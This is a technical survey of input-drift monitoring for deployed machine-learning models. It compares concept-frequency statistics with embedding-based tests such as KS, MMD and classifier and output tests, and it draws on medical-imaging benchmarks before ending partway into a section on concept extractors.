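# Monitoring deployed models for input drift with human-readable concept statistics

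## What input drift is and what a concept statistic measures

Developers train a machine-learning model on one set of data and then deploy it on new data, which may change over the months or years the model is in use. *Input drift* is a change over time in the distribution of the data that a deployed model receives, whether or not the model's accuracy changes. A drift monitor compares recent inputs with a sample of earlier ones, the *reference data*, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Most monitors compare raw measurements or numbers from inside a neural network. Concept-based monitors compare *concepts*, which are properties that a person can name and check, such as "taken indoors" for a photo.

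Suppose a hospital runs a model that looks for disease in chest X-rays. Over a year, the hospital replaces two scanners and opens a cardiac ward, so both the look of the images and the mix of patients change. One monitor turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an input, and reports that the distance between this month's images and the reference images has grown from 0.02 to 0.09. A second monitor checks each image for a visible implanted device, such as a pacemaker, and reports that the share of images with one has risen from 10% to 15%. Both monitors detect a change, but only the second gives the radiology department something specific to investigate.

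The causes in this example are ordinary. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) lists scanner replacement, new acquisition protocols and changes in how common a disease is. Rotalinti (2026), setting out the views of an expert group on medical devices that contain AI, adds that new technology can cause drift even by making measurements more accurate.

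A drift alarm is readable without extra work when the model's inputs are a table of named measurements. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an example from Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation that uses a model to predict which chronic patients risk going into hospital. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring flagged a shift in one blood value, lactate dehydrogenase, which had begun to diverge after a change of test kit that March. The same change in a more important feature could have altered the model's risk scores. The name of the drifting column was a clue that the cause lay in the laboratory. X-rays and restaurant reviews contain only pixels or words, so somebody has to supply names for the features to monitor.

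### What can change

Let x be an input and y its label, the correct answer that the model is meant to predict. P(x) is the distribution of the inputs, P(y) is the proportion of each label, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given an input. The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factored in two ways: P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y).

In covariate shift, or virtual drift, only P(x) changes. More images may show a pacemaker, but the correct answer for any given image stays the same. In *concept drift*, or real drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same image has a different correct answer. For example, if radiologists adopt a new criterion for an enlarged heart, borderline images once considered normal now count as disease.

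A change in label proportions, P(y), tends to change both the input distribution, P(x), and the probability of a label given an input, P(y|x). Suppose pneumonia rises from 5% of patients in autumn to 10% in winter but looks the same in images. In both seasons, a certain opacity appears in 80% of images with pneumonia and 10% of images without it. The share of images with the opacity rises from 13.5% to 17%, which is input drift. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of pneumonia given the opacity also rises, from about 30% to 47%, so P(y|x) has changed too.

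Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) prove in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that a data stream has drift exactly when the data and their time of arrival are statistically dependent. For example, if knowing the date of an X-ray helps predict what the image looks like, the inputs have drifted. This criterion covers sudden changes, gradual changes and patterns that return every winter.

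### Two senses of "concept"

Researchers use drift terminology inconsistently, especially the word "concept". In research on data streams, a concept is what a model has to learn. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define it as the joint distribution P(x, y), so any change in that distribution is concept drift. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, do the same and count a pure change in P(x) as one source of concept drift. Most definitions follow this broad usage, according to Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*. Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, use a stricter definition. They reserve "concept drift" for changes in the target or in its relation to the inputs, and call a change in the inputs "data drift". Applied work also uses the term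 broadly. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* applies "concept drift" to a case where a model received radiographs from another manufacturer's equipment, which changed the inputs and also lowered accuracy.

The strict sense is the useful one for monitoring, because a change in P(y|x) requires new labels, while a change in P(x) may require no action. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, avoids the clash in its glossary by using the term "data drift" for a change in the distribution of inputs a deployed model receives.

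In concept-based monitoring, a concept is a nameable property of a single input, which differs from its meaning in "concept drift". A *concept frequency* is the share of inputs in a batch or time window in which a concept extractor, the model or procedure that judges whether a concept is present, finds that concept. The rise in implanted devices from 10% to 15% is a change in a concept frequency and therefore input drift. Whether concept drift has also occurred cannot be determined from the concept frequency alone. With the new criterion for an enlarged heart, concept drift occurs even though every concept frequency can stay the same.

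### Why monitors watch the inputs

Hospitals often can't track a model's error rate in real time because they don't get the correct answers promptly. According to Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, a diagnosis may take weeks or months, and paying experts to label images continually costs too much. Software can extract labels from written reports, but drift can corrupt that software too. Delays also occur outside medicine. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, gives days or weeks for card fraud, where the bank has to wait for customers to complain, and months to years for insurance claims.

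Sometimes routine use of a model produces no labels. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers a system that signs off normal images without a radiologist. The usual audit, which looks for discrepancies between readers, is then impossible, so the hospital has to create labels by sending a random selection of images to a radiologist.

Labels from a small sample can also mislead when the inputs have changed. If a hospital checks accuracy each month on cases from 90 men and 10 women, the figure will stay much the same even after most of its patients are women. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue for monitoring inputs alongside performance. In their study of 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, a detector that combined the images with the model's outputs picked up the arrival of COVID-19, though with a delay. The model's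 average AUROC, a standard score for how well it ranks diseased images above healthy ones, hardly changed. Averaging may partly explain this, since scores for individual diseases were more sensitive in the study's simulated shifts.

An input monitor cannot detect a change in P(y|x) that leaves P(x) the same, whether it tracks embeddings or concepts. Solozobov injected several kinds of drift into a dataset of about 590,000 transactions and withheld the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators caught every case in which P(x) moved, but none in which only P(y|x) moved. Fraudsters can exploit this gap by keeping their transactions statistically ordinary. The problem isn't trivial even with labels, because standard tests for comparing two samples cannot test a conditional distribution directly, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based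 Digital Health* (2025) notes.

### The three parts of a detector

Formally a drift detector is a simple object. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) defines it as a function that takes a window of descriptions of the data and returns yes or no. Building one means making three choices:

1. a representation, φ(x), which turns each input into numbers;
2. a comparison of the new inputs with reference data, which yields a measure of how far apart they are;
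3. a rule that says how large the measure must be to raise an alarm.

Lu and colleagues divide drift detection into four stages, counting the retrieval of a chunk of data from the stream as a separate stage, and *The Window Dilemma* (2026) keeps their scheme. Retrieval could equally be treated as part of the comparison, since it determines which inputs the detector compares. It matters either way, because the right window size depends on how fast the drift is, which nobody knows beforehand.

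For a concept monitor, φ(x) is 1 if the extractor finds the concept in the input and 0 if it does not. The concept frequency over n inputs is the average,

p = (φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ)) / n,

and the simplest comparison subtracts the same average over the reference data. An embedding monitor can follow the identical recipe. It averages the embeddings of the new images, averages those of the reference images, and takes the length of the difference between the two averages. So the two monitors in the invented hospital need differ only in φ. Single coordinates of an embedding usually have no readable meaning, which is why the distance of 0.09 cannot be turned back into a statement about patients or scanners.

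A concept statistic misses any property that is not on the list, since that property has no φ and therefore no frequency. It can also miss changes in how concepts combine. Hinder and colleagues observe that drift may consist only of a changed correlation between features. Suppose 10% of images show an implanted device and 20% come from a portable scanner, and both figures hold steady all year. If the devices used to be spread evenly over all images and now appear only in the portable ones, the inputs have drifted although neither frequency has changed. A team can add "device on a portable image" as a concept, but only if someone thinks of it. Also, p is the share of images in which the extractor *finds* a device, so a new scanner that makes wires easier to see can raise p even if devices are no more common.

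### False alarms, power and delay

A batch test checks one batch of inputs for drift and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its *false alarm rate* is the probability that it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Its *power* is the probability that it raises an alarm when drift of a given size is present.

We can treat the 10% device share in the reference data as exactly known and raise an alarm if 51 or more images in a batch of 400 show a device. While the true share stays at 10%, the count averages 40 and reaches 51 in about 4% of batches, which is the false alarm rate. If the share rises to 15%, the count averages 60 and reaches 51 in about 91% of batches, which is the power to detect that rise. Raising the threshold to 56 lowers the false alarm rate to below 1% but also lowers the power to about 73%. With batches of 100 images and a threshold of 16, the false alarm rate is again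 about 4%, but the power is only 43%.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, estimates both quantities by simulation. Singh draws 30 daily batches from unchanged data and counts the days with an alarm, then injects a shift and records the fraction of the following days on which the detector responds. A daily test with a 4% false alarm rate will produce, on average, a little more than one false alarm a month.

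A monitor that checks after every input needs different measures, because it will nearly always raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. The *average run length* is the expected number of inputs before the first false alarm, and the *detection delay* is the number of inputs between a change and the alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as the continuous counterparts of the two classical errors, the false alarm and the miss.

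A crude rule raises an alarm as soon as three images in a row show a device. When 10% of images show one, the first alarm comes after 1,110 images on average, which is the average run length. After the share rises to 15%, the average delay is about 350 images. At 100 X-rays a day, the hospital would get a false alarm roughly every 11 days and would detect the real change in three or four days. Requiring four in a row increases the average run length to 11,110 images, or about 16 weeks, and the delay to some 2,300 images, or more than three weeks. Better rules accumulate evidence from all the images and so make much better use of the same data. On a synthetic stream with strong drift, *What Changed?* (2026) reports delays of only 34 to 51 inputs for one fast monitor. Even with better rules, increasing the average run length also increases the delay, so a detection delay means little without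 the corresponding average run length.

### A changed population and a single odd image

Drift is a property of a population of inputs. If the share of X-rays that show a pacemaker changes from 10% to 15%, inspecting any one of those images cannot reveal the change. Lu and colleagues point out that a single instance carries too little information to infer a distribution. Conversely, one bizarre image in a batch of 400 changes a concept's frequency by only a quarter of a percentage point.

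Finding individual unusual inputs, usually called outlier or out-of-distribution detection, is a separate task from detecting drift, though systems sold as monitors often do it instead. Luis and colleagues computed embeddings for 898 chest X-rays at one NHS site and flagged the 78 that lay farthest from the rest. Most of the flagged images had a visible cause, such as poor positioning, an implant or medical device, or an artefact. This is a good result for quality control but weak evidence about drift, because the study set its threshold from the same 898 images, near the cutoff for the most extreme 10%. Such a threshold flags somewhat under 10% of almost any collection, whether or not the inputs have changed. To detect drift, the hospital would have to fix the threshold on earlier images and check whether the flagged share grows in later ones.

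### The cost of a readable representation

People who run monitors want to know what has changed. Kore and colleagues call for interpretable drift detection, arguing that users otherwise struggle to verify an alarm or act on it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a summary of workshops written for the US standards institute NIST, reports one participant's complaint that it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly. Naming the concept that changed might help with that, but demand for readable alarms is not evidence that they lead to better decisions.

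Using named concepts may also make drift harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth: a measure aimed at one expected change detects it quickly but may miss everything else, while a broad measure covers more kinds of change but responds more weakly to each. In their experiments, monitoring concepts raised an alarm sooner when restaurant reviews began to mention ambiance more often, but monitoring embeddings did so when a software update changed the whole structure of AI-drafted clinical notes. The questions to settle are therefore how much detection power a monitor gains or loses when its representation is readable, how many false alarms the reading of concepts adds, and whether people who are told which concept changed are any better at deciding when to intervene.

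## Standard drift detectors and their measured performance

To judge whether using readable concepts reduces detection power, we need to know how well the alternatives perform. Researchers usually compare a new monitor with one or more of four standard detectors: a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on every coordinate, maximum mean discrepancy, a classifier trained to tell old data from new, and a test on the deployed model's own outputs. None of them requires labels for the new data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared versions of all four on images. The formulas and results below follow the 2019 version of the paper.

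### A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on every coordinate

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (KS test) compares a single number per input, such as one coordinate of an embedding. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference inputs for which that number is at most z, and F_new(z) the same share for the new inputs. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

Z = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|.

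Suppose a hospital compares 400 new X-rays with 400 reference X-rays and finds a largest gap of 0.12 on one coordinate. On its own, that gap looks like drift, because the probability of one at least that large if nothing has changed (the p-value) is about 0.006.

But an embedding may have 512 coordinates, and with a 5% threshold for each, about 26 of them would cross it on unchanged data. The Bonferroni correction raises an alarm only when the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the false alarm rate that the hospital accepts and K is the number of coordinates. For 512 coordinates the threshold falls to about 0.0001. A gap of 0.12 then no longer triggers an alarm, because the gap needed rises from 0.10 for a single coordinate to about 0.16. The correction keeps the false alarm rate from exceeding α however the coordinates are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they are correlated.

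After an alarm, a person can see which coordinate moved and in which direction, but this helps only if the coordinate has a human-readable meaning. The test misses changes that affect only how two coordinates vary together, as does a list of concept frequencies.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all coordinates at once. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is

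k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and Rabanser and colleagues base it on the median distance between points. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = mean k(r, r′) + mean k(n, n′) − 2 × mean k(r, n),

where r and r′ are two different reference inputs and n and n′ are two different new ones. If both samples come from the same distribution, an input is on average as similar to members of the other sample as to members of its own, and the terms cancel apart from chance. Subtracting average embeddings, as in the simple monitor described earlier, detects only a change in the average. With this kernel, MMD can also detect a change in spread or shape.

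A permutation test determines whether MMD² is large enough to raise an alarm. The detector pools the two samples, splits the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes MMD². It repeats this many times, for example 999. If b of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original MMD², the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. If b is 11, the p-value is 0.012, and a detector with a 5% threshold raises an alarm.

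The person on duty gets a distance and a p-value, but no indication of which images or properties are responsible for the drift. Rabanser and colleagues tried to find the inputs whose removal would most increase the p-value, and called the results unremarkable. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs it compares grows with the square of the sample size.

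### A classifier that tells old data from new

Another approach trains a classifier to distinguish reference inputs from recent ones, using half of the data for training and the other half for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance. With equal numbers of reference and recent inputs, its number of correct predictions on N held-out inputs then follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5. With 200 held-out inputs, 115 correct predictions are enough for an alarm at the 5% level.

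This detector's classifier assigns each input a probability of being new, so a team can inspect the images it was most confident were new, but they have to work out for themselves what those images have in common. The method also requires training a new classifier for every batch. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) left it out of their comparison in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* because they considered this too impractical for continuous monitoring.

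### Tests on the deployed model's outputs

Black box shift detection uses the deployed model f as the representation and compares the distribution of its outputs f(x) for inputs x from old and new data. It builds on earlier work by Lipton on changes in label proportions. If only those proportions change, the change must show up in the outputs, provided the model's errors don't make different proportions produce the same distribution of predictions.

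There are two common versions. One takes the softmax outputs, the probabilities that the model assigns to each class, and runs a KS test with Bonferroni correction on each class. The other keeps only the predicted class and compares counts with a chi-squared test:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where O is the observed count in each cell of a table with one row for old data and one for new, and E is the count expected if both rows had the same proportions. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia for 40 of 400 reference images and 60 of 400 new ones. The expected count is 50 in each row, X² is 4.57, and the p-value is about 0.03. A test on a concept frequency can use the same table, with "device present" in place of "pneumonia predicted".

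With predicted-class counts, a person can see which class became more common when an alarm occurs. But this explanation is limited to the model's own classes, and a new scanner can raise these counts just as it can raise a concept frequency.

### The 2019 benchmark

Rabanser and colleagues tested these detectors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered the new data by adding noise, rotating and shifting images, removing images of one class, or inserting adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier. Most changes came in several strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. The detectors received between 10 and 10,000 new images, and every test used a 5% significance level. The researchers averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

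| Detector | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on softmax outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Chi-squared test on predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each detector found. An untrained autoencoder (a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, here with random weights) gave the best MMD results. Softmax outputs did best overall, even though many of the shifts broke the assumption that only label proportions change. The old-versus-new classifier did badly on small samples, partly because it must use half of them for training.

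Reducing the softmax outputs to a single predicted class cut the detection rate at 100 images by more than half. Many concept monitors also reduce a score to a yes or no before counting, so they may lose sensitivity too.

The averages depend heavily on the mix of shifts tested. KS tests on softmax outputs detected 70% of the strongest rotations and translations with 100 images, but only 10% of the weakest noise even with 10,000. Removing images of the digit or class numbered zero, which changes the frequency of one nameable property, was also hard to detect, with detection rates of 7% at 100 images, 40% at 1,000 and 70% at 10,000. Some of those cases were hard for any method, because removing a tenth of the zeros only lowers their share from about 10% to 9%.

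### Alarms on harmless differences

Two of the alarms in *Failing Loudly* came from differences that did no damage. One was a shift between MNIST's official training and test images, a split that researchers generally treat as random. Rabanser and colleagues found that many of the images the old-versus-new classifier ranked as most distinctive were sixes. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the difference was real, though too small to matter.

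The other case used COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. The reference data showed the objects at angles from 0 to 175 degrees, and the new data showed them from 180 to 355 degrees. The detectors raised an alarm, although the model's accuracy did not fall. When the researchers shuffled all the angles together, the detectors raised no alarm.

To separate such cases from harmful drift, Rabanser and colleagues proposed labelling a few of the most shifted inputs:

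1. Train the old-versus-new classifier and rank the new inputs by how confidently it calls them new.
2. Have an expert label the inputs at the top of the ranking.
3. Compare those labels with the deployed model's predictions. If the model does badly, treat the drift as harmful.

In their experiments, this method separated harmful from harmless shifts using 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than inputs, or 10 to 100 labels for a batch of 10,000 images. They acknowledged that it is a strong assumption to have an expert available who can label inputs correctly. The method also measures accuracy where the inputs have changed most, so it can overstate the harm to the batch as a whole, though that is probably the right direction to err for a safety check.

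### Chest X-rays around the arrival of COVID-19

Tests with simulated noise on small images provide little evidence of how well drift detectors work in hospitals. Kore and colleagues ran one of the few tests on a large natural shift, using X-rays from Ontario. They applied MMD with a permutation test to three representations: a 512-number embedding from an autoencoder trained on chest X-rays, the deployed model's 14 disease probabilities, and the two joined together.

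For COVID-19, each test compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with 30 days between the periods. When the pandemic left too few patients in a period, the researchers lengthened it until they had enough images. The joint detector flagged both the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave. Both periods moved forward over time, so the reference images included COVID-19 cases by the end of the wave, which helps explain the second alarm. The same design could miss a slow drift that produces little change over any two months.

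Kore and colleagues also simulated changes in the patient population, comparing 4,000 new images with 4,000 reference images. They replaced between 5% and 50% of the new images with images from one group. The joint detector flagged a shift when 5% of the images were replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35, which raises that group's share from about 6% to 11%. For patients over 65, it flagged a shift only when 30% were replaced, which raises their share from about 62% to 73%. Rarity alone does not explain the difference, because the detectors were more sensitive to an increase in inpatients, the largest patient class, than to an increase in outpatients.

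A sample of 500 images was enough to detect the effect of a pandemic but not a large change in the balance of men and women. When the researchers increased the share of men, a test with 500 images never gave a p-value below 0.1, whatever the size of the change. With 4,000 images, the p-value fell below 0.05 once the replacement reached 40%. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect that many.

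### Outputs, embeddings and the choice of network

Later studies of medical images explain why detectors rank differently from one benchmark to the next. Roschewitz and colleagues compared KS tests on model outputs with MMD on embeddings, using chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. The output tests were much better at detecting a change in how common the disease was, but poor at detecting changes unrelated to the diagnosis. On chest X-rays, they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. With 250 mammography examinations, they detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while MMD detected at least 80% with embeddings from every trained network.

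Kore and colleagues had found outputs nearly as sensitive to drift as the joint representation, including when patient groups changed. The later study's result is probably compatible with theirs. Its chest X-ray model predicted only pneumonia, so its outputs carried less information about the patient than those of Kore and colleagues' model, which predicted 14 findings. Kore and colleagues also used up to four times as many images.

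Detection also depends on which network produces the embedding. Roschewitz and colleagues found that tests using embeddings from networks trained to predict labels, including the deployed model, missed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% even with large samples. With networks trained without labels, the tests detected 85% of the changes in that share with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. A plausible reason is that a network trained for one diagnosis discards information it doesn't need for that diagnosis. Combining the output tests with MMD on embeddings from a network trained without labels gave detection rates above 80% for nearly every shift at 1,000 images.

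*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared drift detectors using 130,486 retinal images. The old-versus-new classifier, which did badly on small samples in 2019, outperformed KS tests on the model's outputs and a version of MMD with a learned kernel. With 500 images for training and 500 for the test, it detected every shift towards lower-quality images and every shift towards patients with additional diseases, though all three methods detected the latter easily.

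Koch and colleagues simulated extreme shifts, in which the new data contained only the group in question. Even so, they needed 30,000 training images to detect a change from about 60% women to 100% women 79% of the time. Detection also depended on a powerful network. With a shallow one, the detection rate for the quality shift fell from 100% to 18% with 500 test images.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) compares drift tests on embeddings with drift tests on model outputs. The researchers applied 30 alterations, such as blur, rotation and lower contrast, to chest X-rays and ran MMD on 200 reference images and 200 altered ones. Across two disease models, tests on embeddings raised an alarm in 97% of cases and tests on outputs in 52%.

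In another experiment, the embeddings were changed only in directions that the model's last layer ignores. Every output stayed the same to within rounding error, but the embedding test raised an alarm in all six trials, while the output test raised none. An embedding monitor can therefore correctly detect a change in the data that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

The embedding test raises more alarms than the output test but cannot fully replace it. In a follow-up with two other networks, Badea and colleagues shifted the outputs directly. The output test detected all four of the larger shifts, and the embedding test detected none. The embedding test compressed each embedding to its 64 main directions of variation, and it also missed a change constructed to lie outside them.

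### False alarms on unchanged data

Most of these detectors keep to their intended false alarm rate when old and new samples come from the same pool. Koch and colleagues measured rates close to the intended 5%. Roschewitz and colleagues did too, except for output tests on mammograms, where the rate was somewhat higher. Badea and colleagues got one or two alarms in each set of 30 unaltered windows. That is consistent with 5%, but 30 windows are too few for a precise estimate. For two alarms, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 22%.

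Detectors with a fixed threshold are less reliable than statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Companies often use the population stability index, which sorts a measurement into bins and sums (n − r) × ln(n / r) over them, where r and n are the old and new shares in each bin. A common rule raises an alarm above 0.2, whatever the sample size. Singh applied it to 14 columns of census data for 30 simulated days without drift. With 50 inputs a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days, with 100 on 29, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 350 or more on none. With ten bins, a batch of 50 puts only about five inputs in each, so the shares can change substantially by chance. KS tests on the same data raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size.

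Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the corrected and uncorrected counts are identical for every detector at every batch size. Without a correction, 14 independent tests at the 5% level would raise an alarm on about half of all days, so the "uncorrected" KS tests may already have included a correction.

All these rates describe data in which nothing has changed. Real hospital data varies because of quiet weekends, winter illnesses and patients who return for several scans, but random sampling from a pool removes most of that variation. Roschewitz and colleagues kept all the images from one mammogram examination together when they shuffled the data, because treating them as independent would inflate the false alarm rate. A team that doesn't group images this way, or that compares August with January, should expect more alarms than the nominal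 5%, and many of them will reflect real but harmless differences.

### Embeddings of text

There is less evidence on text. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*, argue that KS tests and MMD become slow and ineffective on large streams of text, images and audio. Their alternative, DriftLens, fits a multivariate normal distribution to the reference embeddings and another to each new window, then measures the distance between them. It does this for the whole window and for each predicted class, so a person can see which class is most affected. They report that it beat earlier detectors in 15 of 17 combinations of model and data and ran at least five times faster. These are the developers' own tests, but they suggest that a monitor based on embeddings need not be slow, which removes one possible argument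 for using concepts instead.

Bruin (2025), in *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, tracked a recommendation model over eight years of Amazon reviews. Simple distances between embedding vectors gave a warning an average of 87 days before the model's performance dropped. Measures that compare whole distributions, such as MMD, often gave a warning only after the drop but produced fewer false alarms. The 87-day average is hard to interpret because a detector that raises many alarms will often have raised one in the months before a drop, even if the two are unrelated.

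### Changes confined to one feature

A *sparse shift* is confined to a few coordinates, while a *dense shift* consists of small changes spread over many. Detectors that combine all coordinates into one distance can miss a sparse shift because the unchanged coordinates add noise. In Singh's experiment, only the age column drifted, by up to 20 years over ten days. With 200 inputs a day, KS tests on separate columns raised an alarm on 90% of the days after the drift began, the old-versus-new classifier on 46%, and MMD on none. MMD may have failed partly because a weighting column in the census data, with values in the hundreds of thousands, obscured the change in age. Singh's description of the data preparation mentions no rescaling.

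In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues found a similar weakness in a larger comparison. They inserted drift into seven real tabular datasets and ranked 14 detectors that run continuously on a stream. Twelve track the model's errors and receive every correct answer immediately, an advantage that few deployed systems have. Only ABCD(X) monitors the input features alone.

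When Cerqueira and colleagues abruptly shuffled the order of all the features, ABCD(X) ranked first on every dataset. When they removed all inputs with above-median values of a single feature, its average rank was 12.7 out of 14. They conclude that detectors that don't use labels do better on changes in the features than on changes in the labels, but for ABCD(X) this was true only when the features were shuffled. Removing the above-median inputs is a large change, and a test on that feature alone should detect it easily.

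## How inputs are turned into concept scores

A test on the right feature can easily detect a sparse shift, but photographs and written reviews have no ready-made features to test. A concept extractor supplies them by scoring every input on every concept. Researchers build extractors in four main ways: they train a classifier on labelled examples, compare an image with a phrase, name the features of a sparse autoencoder, or ask a language model questions about each input. These approaches differ in how much labelling they require and how much computation they use per input. They also produce different kinds of scores, some of which cannot serve as concept frequencies.

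### Classifiers trained on labelled concepts

A concept classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each concept on a fixed list. The best-known examples are parts of concept bottleneck models, which first predict the concepts and then derive the final answer from the concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tests this design on grading osteoarthritis on a four-level scale from knee X-rays and on identifying bird species from photographs.

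Let a be the embedding of an input. As Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) set out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, most versions compute the concept scores as

c = σ(Wa + b),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each row of W is a direction in the embedding space that represents one concept. A further linear layer turns c into the final answer. Joint training of the two layers minimises

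(error on the final answer) + λ × (error on the concepts).

The constant λ sets how much weight training gives to the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the value that gave the most accurate final answers while keeping the concepts accurate, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that its results depend heavily on this choice. A monitor needs only c, so a team can train the concept layer on its own and avoid the compromise between concept accuracy and final-answer accuracy.

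Labels are the main expense. The knee experiments used 36,369 X-rays, each graded for ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of 11,788 images of 200 species, labelled with 312 attributes. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), researchers usually use a reduced set of 112 concepts, in which all images of a species get the same labels by majority vote.

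With such labels, a gull with its bill tucked under a wing still counts as having a yellow bill. A classifier can therefore predict the label by recognising the species. A monitor built on that classifier would track the mix of species and could miss a change within one, such as more young birds with dull bills. Because the raw annotations vary within a species, Zhou and colleagues limited an experiment on white crowns to labels for which an image's own annotation agreed with the majority for its species.

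Sometimes concept labels can be taken from existing records. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses chest X-rays with 13 labels taken from radiologists' written reports. One label marks whether the patient has any support device, such as a pacemaker. The hospital in the earlier example could therefore train an extractor for devices without asking anyone to label images, though the extractor would inherit any mistakes made in reading the reports.

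Once trained, the classifier takes little compute to run, because one pass through the network scores every concept. If the deployed model already computes a suitable embedding, the only extra computation is a single matrix multiplication. Adding a concept takes more work, since it requires new labels and more training.

### Comparing an image with a phrase

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. Its developers trained them on a very large set of captioned images from the web so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. Any phrase can therefore act as a concept. If f(x) is the embedding of image x and g(t) the embedding of phrase t, the score is their cosine similarity:

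s(x, t) = ⟨f(x), g(t)⟩ / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖).

The score lies between −1 and 1 and rises as the two embeddings point in more similar directions. The user needs no labelled images. Earlier methods for finding a concept's direction required positive and negative examples of each concept, a laborious step that Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues set out to remove in *Text2Concept*. Each input requires one pass through the image network and a very small calculation for each phrase.

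Negated phrases work badly as concepts because CLIP's text network represents a word and its negation similarly. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) reports an average similarity of 0.87 between words in a large vocabulary and the same words preceded by "not". A score for "an X-ray without a pacemaker" would therefore behave much like a score for "an X-ray with a pacemaker". Antonyms also had a high average similarity, 0.72.

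#### Text-to-Concept

The deployed model is often a different network from CLIP, with an embedding space that has no text attached. In a longer paper on the same method, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, connect the two spaces with a linear map. They pass the training images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, through both networks and choose a matrix W and a vector b to minimise the average of

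‖Wᵀh(x) + b − f(x)‖²,

where h(x) is the other network's embedding and f(x) is CLIP's. The score for a phrase is then the cosine similarity between Wᵀh(x) + b and g(t). After fitting the map once, a team can add any number of concepts without more training.

The researchers checked the scores against RIVAL10, an image collection with labels for 28 attributes. The scores predicted the attributes with an AUROC of 0.8, meaning that an image with the attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time. When the networks had to name what an image showed, most recognised colours better than CLIP itself but read digits only slightly better than chance. A plausible explanation is that digits help little in classifying ImageNet photographs.

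The scores describe the deployed model's own representation of its inputs, which is an advantage for monitoring. But they cannot recover information that the model has discarded, whatever phrase is used.

#### SpLiCE

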